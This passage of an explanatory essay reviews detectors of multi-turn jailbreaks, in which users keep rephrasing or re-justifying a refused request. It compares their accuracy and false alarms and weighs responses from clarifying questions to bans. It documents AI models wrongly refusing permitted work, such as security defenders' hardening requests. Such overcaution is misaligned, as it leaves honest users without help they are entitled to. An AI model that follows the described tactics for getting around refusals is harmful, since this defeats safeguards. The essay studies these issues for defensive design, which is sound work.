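| *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* | compares a message's effect on the model with that of known unsafe prompts | a set of unsafe prompts | 9% on artificial chats, 91% on real ones | no better than chance |

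The hierarchical detector has the best overall result. On a benchmark of 14,038 conversations, it caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks, and its F1 score, which combines this recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 93.94%. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest general-purpose model in the comparison, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8% of harmless conversations, about twice the hierarchical detector's rate. The detector was trained for this task and Claude was not, so the comparison mainly shows that a small specialised model can detect jailbreaks well.

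Its first network turns each message or reply into a summary of 768 numbers. The second compares these summaries with one another and can also look at individual words for more detail. Replacing the second network with a plain average of the summaries lowered recall to 75.6% and raised the false positive rate to 4.6%. Averaging therefore loses evidence in a learned detector as well as in a hand-written formula.

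In another variant, the second network could compare the summaries but had no access to the original wording. Recall hardly changed, at 90.8%, but the false positive rate nearly doubled to 5.1% because the detector also flagged harmless instructional conversations. So the relations between turns were enough to find most attacks, but the detector needed the wording to avoid flagging honest users whose turns were related in similar ways.

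*THRD* uses a formula, but one whose inputs are judgements by a language model. The model rates the latest message from 1 to 5. It also judges whether the conversation so far looks like an attack and whether the last answer might help someone do harm. If *R* is the rating and *H* combines the other two judgements, the score is

*R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × *H*

The history counts in full when the latest message looks harmless and is ignored when that message already has the top rating. The score gets an extra penalty if it has not fallen over the last three turns. A medium score makes the chatbot answer cautiously, and a high one makes it refuse.

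In one test, 1.6% of attacks succeeded against the full system, compared with 26.1% when it did not judge the history. The order of the messages mattered much less. When the researchers shuffled the history before the model judged it, attack success rose only from 0.7% to 1.3% on one chatbot and from 0.8% to 1.2% on another. This insensitivity to order would be a drawback in Colin's case, where the evidence is that a new reason followed a refusal.

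Scoring more of the conversation together can make a detector less accurate. The gradient-based detector calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make the model more likely to agree to a message. Unsafe prompts tend to push the parameters in a similar direction, so the detector measures how closely the change for a new message matches that direction. On Llama 3.1 8B, it had an AUC of 0.81 when it scored each user message separately and took the highest score, 0.76 when it scored three at a time, and 0.74 when it scored all of them together. The researchers attribute this to harmless messages diluting the signal from the dangerous one, which is also the weakness of averaging. On Qwen2.5-7B, scoring the full history worked best, but no setting did much better than chance.

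### Which harmless conversations the tests used

The false positive rates in the table aren't comparable, because each test used different harmless material. In the gradient study, the detector scored an AUC of 0.98 against 183 artificial chats about subjects such as cooking and travel, but only 0.76 against 2,000 real WildChat conversations. A threshold that flagged 9% of the artificial chats flagged 91% of the real ones, so a company that chose it using only the artificial chats would have blocked most harmless conversations.

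A detector can also score well on a badly chosen collection by learning the wrong thing. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, point out that every gradual attack in CoSafe, a collection used in several studies, has three user messages, while every comparison conversation has one. A program that counts messages gets a perfect score, but on real traffic it would flag anyone who sent a follow-up. Mishra and colleagues built their own benchmark from pairs of conversations of equal length on the same topic.

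Kuo and colleagues give no false positive rate. Their training dialogues all came from attack strategies, and the labellers knew the attacker's aim from the start, which is information that a moderator of a live service doesn't have. With the moderator attached, GPT-4.1's accuracy on a standard test of general knowledge fell from 91.3% to 87.2%. This drop is an indirect sign of false alarms, since the warnings probably interfered with some harmless questions.

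*THRD*'s false positive rates come from single prompts, such as harmless questions about how to kill a computer process. The chatbots wrongly refused 9.6% and 16.0% of these prompts without the defence, and *THRD* added only 2.8 percentage points in each case. Once *THRD* has refused a message, it also refuses every later message in the conversation without examining it. This feature would affect honest users most, but the single-prompt tests leave it out.

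If *THRD* refused the opening request about the car, it would also refuse Ruth's explanation about her keys and Colin's short story. It would never examine the turns after the first refusal, which distinguish the two users. Permanent refusal did reduce attack success from 5.2% to 1.6% in one test. The researchers describe it as suited to settings where security comes first and possibly too strict for general use, and it is a poor fit for a chatbot that so often misreads harmless requests.

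### Attacks the detector hasn't met

A detector trained on particular attacks may fail on others, and Kuo and colleagues' results suggest that this varies a great deal. They tested their moderator on three types of attack, two of which aren't among the sources they name for their training data. The moderator worked about as well against one of these two, which escalates gradually, as against the attack it had trained on, but it made hardly any difference against the other, in which several AI agents plan the conversation together. The benefit also depended on which chatbot received the warnings. On o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, average attack success fell from 85% to 58%, a much smaller drop than on GPT-4.1.

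The gradient-based detector did worse. It could partly recognise attacks that people had written, but on 149 successful attacks by an automated method that escalates gradually, its AUC was 0.50 for single messages and 0.31 for three at a time. A score below 0.5 means it usually rated the attacks as safer than ordinary conversations.

*THRD* has no training data, so in a sense every attack is new to it. It did well against both types of multi-turn attack in its test, though its researchers chose the thresholds to give a good balance between missed attacks and wrongful refusals. In one set, more than 70% of the attacks first triggered a refusal at the second turn or later, so the history does help to detect attacks. But the three judgements took 15 to 22 seconds per turn on the researchers' hardware.

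Mishra and colleagues trained a detector on artificial conversations and tested it on 750 attacks written by people and 222 harmless conversations, all with three user messages. The detector reached an AUC of 0.919. Two similar filters, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, had both been almost perfect on the artificial conversations, but on this test Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695 while Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997. Their scores on the artificial conversations therefore did not predict which filter would do better on attacks written by people.

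*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial detector that updates a compact memory after each message instead of rereading the conversation. The detector reached an F1 of 0.84 on 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations, against 0.67 for the best open alternatives. This result is harder to assess because the company hasn't released its full set of 437,058 training conversations. Some test conversations came from the same collections as the training data, though not the same examples, so part of the detector's advantage may come from familiarity with how those collections were made.

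### How much reformulation contributes

None of these tests measures how much a detector gains from recognising that a user has reformulated a refused request. The hierarchical detector comes closest, because its training data includes 4,657 conversations where someone keeps rephrasing a refused request until the model gives in. But its benchmark lists no such category, and the results aren't broken down by type of attack. Its designers expect it to notice when a user returns to a refused topic, but they didn't test that separately.

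The benchmark's harmless conversations have a matching gap, with no category for people like Ruth, who explain themselves after a mistaken refusal. They do include 390 short conversations with polite follow-ups, which the researchers added because a detector can confuse thanks with an attempt to get past a refusal. Some of the real conversations in the harmless set may include people like Ruth, but a detector could flag every such person without raising the overall false positive rate much.

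Other detectors use related signals that could miss a user who keeps rephrasing the same refused request. Mishra and colleagues track how quickly the model's refusal rate is falling, which shows that a chatbot is starting to comply. Ten refusals in a row produce no fall, so the signal would stay flat through the most persistent probing. They also measure how far the conversation has moved from its starting point, and Albrethsen and colleagues look for gradual changes in what the user wants. Colin's goal stays the same, so a detector that looks for changing goals may find little.

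Corll's check for near-verbatim repetition treats retrying as a separate feature, but there is no comparison of the rule with and without the check, so the separate contribution of reformulation is unmeasured.

To measure how much a detector gains from a label for whether each post-refusal turn keeps the refused goal, researchers would need a collection of conversations in which a chatbot had refused both honest and probing users, with each user's type known. They could then run the same detector with and without the label and compare recall at the same false positive rate. Many of the honest users would need to have retried, because if only probing users did, retrying alone would identify them.

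## False alarms: what persistence says about intent

Suppose a detector establishes beyond doubt that Colin has asked for the same method four times. The company still has to decide what this says about him. It might reason as follows:

1. The chatbot refused the user's request.
2. The user kept trying to get the same content.
3. An honest user would have stopped or explained.
4. So the user probably means harm.

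The conclusion is only probable, so a few exceptions don't refute the argument. The argument fails if honest users often meet the first two conditions and often break the rule in the third.

### When the refusal is the mistake

A refusal counts against the user only if the chatbot was right to refuse. Researchers measure mistaken refusals with collections of harmless prompts that look dangerous. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on several of these collections. Two other models judged each reply, and Jordan counted it as a refusal only when both agreed that it was one.

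| Collection | Prompts | Refusals written by the model, across six models | Anthropic's Opus 5: written refusals | Opus 5: blocked by a separate filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (2023) | 250 | 0.4–2.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (2024) | 1,319 | 6.2–32.8% | 6.2% | 17.4% |
| FalseReject (2025) | 1,187 | 15.2–45.2% | 15.7% | 13.0% |

XSTest is now too easy to reveal much about current models, but all six models still refuse some of the harmless prompts in FalseReject. FalseReject uses prompts chosen to provoke refusals, so ordinary users will encounter far fewer refusals.

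The last column matters because a filter can stop a message before the model answers it. Across all 7,664 prompts in Jordan's test, some of them harmful, the filter blocked Opus 5 in 794 cases and the model itself wrote 790 refusals. When an honest user explains a request to the model, the filter may therefore be what blocked it.

Jordan also sent each refused harmless prompt four more times. Depending on the model, between 2% and 15% of these prompts got a mixture of refusals and answers. A looser rule for replies on which the judges disagreed raised the share to between 22% and 34%, so these figures are rough. Most refusals were stable, but some users who sent the same words again would get an answer.

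Mistaken refusals seem to be rare on most subjects. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low rates of them for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. Biology and computer security are exceptions, and Anthropic said in September that its filters for Fable 5.1 would still block some harmless uses out of caution, though fewer than at Fable 5's launch.

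When a request triggered Fable 5's filters, a weaker model answered instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. But the news report *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* says the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

Making a model safer can add to the problem of false alarms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%, in a field where companies watch closely for probing.

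### Who gets refused by mistake

The clearest evidence concerns people who defend computer systems. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts, all from defenders in a national college competition where students protect live systems from professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, but 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software. They refused no requests about reading logs.

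These rates include replies that gave only vague, generic help, so outright refusals were less common. Current models may also do better. Even so, the pattern is a problem for a detector, because refusals were most common for work that defenders can't avoid.

Some of the students said in their prompts that they were on the defending team or had permission. The models refused 21.8% of these prompts, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues removed the statements but kept the tasks, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Students might have explained themselves more when the task was more sensitive, but that can't account for the whole difference. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks.

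The overall refusal rate implies that only about 6% of the prompts contained such a statement. Honest people evidently don't usually explain themselves, at least in an opening message, and those who did were more likely to be refused.

This seems to conflict with *Useless but Safe?*, in which users got much more of the information they needed when they stated a harmless purpose. The two studies tested different models and different kinds of statement. Stating a purpose can show a model what sort of answer would help, while a user who claims permission is asking the model to take their word for it. A user who has just been refused can't know which kind of explanation will work.

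*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving stated intent less weight. It proposes that models judge a request by its technical content and weigh the risk of attack against the benefit to defenders. This would make both Colin's excuses and Ruth's true explanations less useful, and Ruth could get an answer only by asking for something narrower.

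False alarms probably affect other groups too, though the evidence is thinner. A doctor may need to ask about fatal doses, and a person writing in a second language may reword a question to be understood. Both could resemble someone who is probing. This is inferred from how detectors work rather than measured.

### One subject, several questions

The second premise is that the user kept seeking the same content, but a detector may have detected only that the user stayed on the same subject.

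Campbell and colleagues' results show how an honest person could receive several refusals while asking different questions. Among the ten nearest neighbours of each refused prompt, measured by embeddings, the models had refused 32.7%, compared with about 12% of prompts overall. Because refusals cluster by meaning, a defender investigating one break-in may ask five different questions and have several refused. If the detector links requests by subject, it will record those questions as repeated attempts to get the same content.

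The earlier test for whether two requests share a goal would separate many of these questions, because an answer to one wouldn't satisfy another. It helps less when a user asks for a smaller part of what the chatbot refused. In one sense the goal is new, since a full answer wouldn't supply everything the user first wanted, but the user is still seeking some of the refused content. Both an honest person who compromises and an attacker who collects pieces would make such a request.

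### When trying again is the official advice

Honest users also break the rule in the third premise. Searchers who tried five queries still usually found what they wanted, and people who wrote again after a refusal most often returned to the same request.

OpenAI even tells some users to revise and retry blocked requests. In its help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, it advises people whose content the product won't show to check the usage policies. If the policies allow the request, they should try again with a narrower scope and only the context needed to explain what they want. For security work, OpenAI recommends focusing on a defensive outcome.

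A user who follows this advice will send a second message on the same subject with a more innocent framing. If the work is defensive, that message is a clarification, but a detector that counts changes of framing after a refusal would still count it. OpenAI adds that new wording doesn't change whether a request is allowed, so its advice doesn't justify Colin's approach. But a company that invites another attempt can't fairly treat that attempt as evidence of bad intent.

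Stopping after one refusal is little evidence of harmless intent, because a person with a harmful purpose can look for the information elsewhere.

### Why Colin still looks suspicious

Colin's record is still evidence of intent despite most of these objections. A mistaken refusal would explain why he tried again, but it doesn't easily explain why he dropped each reason for a new one. The more often he did this, the harder it is to believe that he was correcting a misunderstanding.

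He may still be locked out of his own car. In that case he is lying to get round the refusal, but he means no harm.

The argument therefore treats two conclusions as one, though they need different evidence. If a user keeps changing the framing of a request but not its goal, that is fairly good evidence that they are trying to get past a refusal. Judging whether they mean harm depends much more on the content they want. Many people have an innocent reason to open a locked car, but very few have one for seeking detailed help with a biological weapon, so the same persistence would be far more alarming in the second case. Linder and colleagues include the expected number of legitimate users among the five things to weigh in a refusal policy, and a company could use the same estimate when it interprets persistence.

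A company doesn't always have to establish the second conclusion before it acts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists attempts to circumvent its safeguards among the uses its policies may prohibit, so OpenAI can act on the attempt itself. How severely it should act still depends on the likely harm.

### How many flags would be right

A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on the base rate. If *r* is the recall, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate, then

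precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The table uses the 90.8% recall and 1.20% false positive rate from Corll's test. The first row uses that test's base rate, and the third uses the rate from the earlier example, one real attempt in a thousand sessions.

| Base rate | Real attempts caught, per million sessions | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 49,940 | 11,340 | 81.5% |
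| 1% | 9,080 | 11,880 | 43% |
| 0.1% | 908 | 11,988 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 91 | 11,999 | 0.8% |

The number of harmless sessions flagged hardly changes from row to row, but the number of attackers present does. A company that reports only the number of flags therefore can't tell whether its detector is catching attackers or flagging harmless users, such as novelists.

Better recall wouldn't help much. At a base rate of one in a thousand, catching every attempt would raise precision to only 7.7%. For half of the flags to be correct, the company would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%, or one harmless session in 1,100.

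The real rate of false alarms could also be higher than Corll measured. Corll built the harmless set only from WildChat conversations in which every turn was labeled non-toxic. This leaves out many of the people a detector of probing would have to judge, such as a crime writer whose scenes are violent or a security defender who pastes in malicious code.

False alarms also add up over time. If they occurred at random, an honest person with 100 sessions a year would have about a 70% chance of at least one that year. But they would probably affect the same people repeatedly, because someone who writes role-play this week is likely to write it next week. A rule that bans users after several flags would then count the same error several times as evidence of misconduct.

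A refusal is some evidence that a request is harmful, since models refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones. In OpenAI's own test of harmless biology prompts, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.978 for avoiding mistaken refusals, which suggests that it refuses roughly 2.2% of them. Suppose this rate held in real use, one biology request in a thousand was harmful, and the model refused every harmful one. Out of a million requests, it would refuse 1,000 harmful and 21,978 harmless ones. About 4.4% of refused requests would be harmful, more than 40 times the rate among all requests, but about 19 in 20 would still be harmless.

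Colin's three retries would raise that 4.4% further. With the invented rates used earlier, an ordinary retry doubles the odds and a retry with a new reason quadruples them. Three ordinary retries would therefore bring the probability to about 27%, and three with new reasons would bring it to about 74%. Both results are too high if one retry makes the next more likely, but the gap between them shows why changes of reason matter so much. Even at 74%, about a quarter of the people who behaved exactly like Colin would be harmless.

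A second check can remove many of the remaining mistakes. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of the true flags in the one-in-a-thousand example and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. That leaves 817 real attempts and 599 harmless sessions, a precision of 58%. The improvement depends on the reviewer having information that the first check didn't use, because a second program that reacts to the same phrases as the first will repeat its mistakes.

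### Matching the response to the cost of a mistake

A company has to choose what to do with a flag that is probably wrong. Let *p* be the chance that the flag is right, *H* the harm that a response would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost to an honest user if it isn't. The response is worthwhile when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

At a precision of 7%, a detector flags about 13 honest users for every real attempt it catches. A response is justified only if the benefit of stopping one attempt outweighs the harm to those 13 users. Asking the user a short question easily meets that test, but a ban is hard to justify unless the content is extremely dangerous.

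| Response | Cost to an honest user | Effect on a probing user |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | one more message | gives another chance to invent a reason |
| Partial answer | missing detail | withholds the most useful part |
| Closer automated checks | delays, perhaps more refusals | makes success less likely |
| Human review | a stranger reads private messages | makes a long campaign easier to notice |
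| Ending the conversation | loss of the thread | lasts until the user opens another |
| Account action | loss of some or all access | lasts until the user gets another account |

A clarifying question is least disruptive when it comes early, before an honest user has had to guess what went wrong. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Sonnet 5 model tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal sooner than earlier models did. Asking gives Ruth a fair chance to mention her keys and gives the company something to compare with any later explanation, though it can't establish that her answer is true.

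The case for partial answers rests partly on how people react to them. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people each rated eight chatbot replies. For each reply, the researchers gave the participant a request and a harmless or malicious motive. The reply was a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal that suggested an alternative, or a partial answer that gave general information but nothing the user could act on.

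People liked full answers best, whatever motive they were assigned. Partial answers came next, and lowered ratings less than half as much as flat refusals did. Overall, motive made almost no difference compared with whether the reply matched what people expected. Pasch also found that people strongly dislike refusals. In direct comparisons with a normal answer, refusals on ethical grounds won only 4% of the votes.

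The participants were role-playing, though, and saw one prepared reply at a time. Zheng, Hu and colleagues didn't test whether they would have tried again. The study's partial answers were deliberately vague and never stated that anything was being withheld. In a real session, a user who doesn't realise that the chatbot has declined may keep asking for the missing detail, and the detector will have no clear refusal from which to start counting repeated attempts. Stating what a partial answer leaves out would avoid both problems, though people might like the answer less.

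Closer automated checks do little harm if they only delay replies. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for software developers, describes delaying a reply for further checks as a first step when a user may be breaking the rules. The help page tells users that seeing such a check doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra can apply a stricter standard to users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, refusing a broader range of requests that have both harmless and harmful uses. This makes sense if the flag is right, but a wrongly flagged user will get more mistaken refusals, have more reasons to try again, and produce more of the behaviour that led to the flag. A company could limit this by ignoring retries that follow refusals caused only by the stricter standard.

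OpenAI uses human reviewers partly because automated systems can miss intent and nuance. OpenAI says trained staff read a flagged conversation in context and look for any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer investigation or revoke access, and users can appeal. When a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police.

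Reviewers can consider far more than a score, but reviewing takes a lot of time. In the one-in-a-thousand example, the detector raises 12,896 flags per million sessions. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 1,075 hours, most of it spent reading honest people's messages. So it makes sense to send reviewers only the cases where the possible harm is serious.

Anthropic lets some of its models end a conversation (Jackson, August 2025, *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect ‘Model Welfare’*). The company introduced the feature for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, mainly as a precaution in case such models have welfare that distressing conversations could harm. According to Anthropic, Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks. Claude isn't supposed to do so when someone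 may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

The user can't continue the ended conversation but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message. This limits the harm from ending a conversation by mistake, but it also means the feature does little to stop a determined user.

Account action has the most serious consequences, and OpenAI describes it in the most detail. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* says the company expects people to seek dangerous biological and chemical help mainly through persistent probing. OpenAI worries less about a single reply that slips through because it thinks an attacker would need repeated help over many steps, so it makes sense to monitor the account. Repeated attempts can lead to deeper automated review and sometimes manual review.

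After that, OpenAI may add monitoring, block more, invite the user to apply for trusted access, restrict some abilities, or suspend or ban the account. The company calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that it may flag some valuable defensive work.

OpenAI takes similar steps with software companies that build on its models. When a customer repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the customer loses access. If the customer supplies an identifier for each of its users, OpenAI can instead block an individual user, so the others keep access. OpenAI reserves this block for violations it is highly confident about, which is the right standard because, according to its guide, it can't currently unblock an identifier.

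In milder cases, too, a mistake can persist after the user complains. An earlier version of the help page said that a thumbs-down on a reply "does not immediately remove account-level checks". The current version sends people to customer support if OpenAI repeatedly blocks a clearly harmless request.

Trusted access avoids having to infer intent from messages, because the company checks who the user is and what the work is for. In OpenAI's tests, the version of GPT-6 Astra for approved defenders completed 92% of tasks that involved proving a security flaw was real, compared with 2.4% for the standard version. A verified defender therefore has much less need to reword requests. But verification takes time and suits professionals better than students, novelists or people locked out of their cars. The company still has to judge those users by their messages alone, and OpenAI's account of its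 enforcement includes no figure for how many honest users are caught by mistake.
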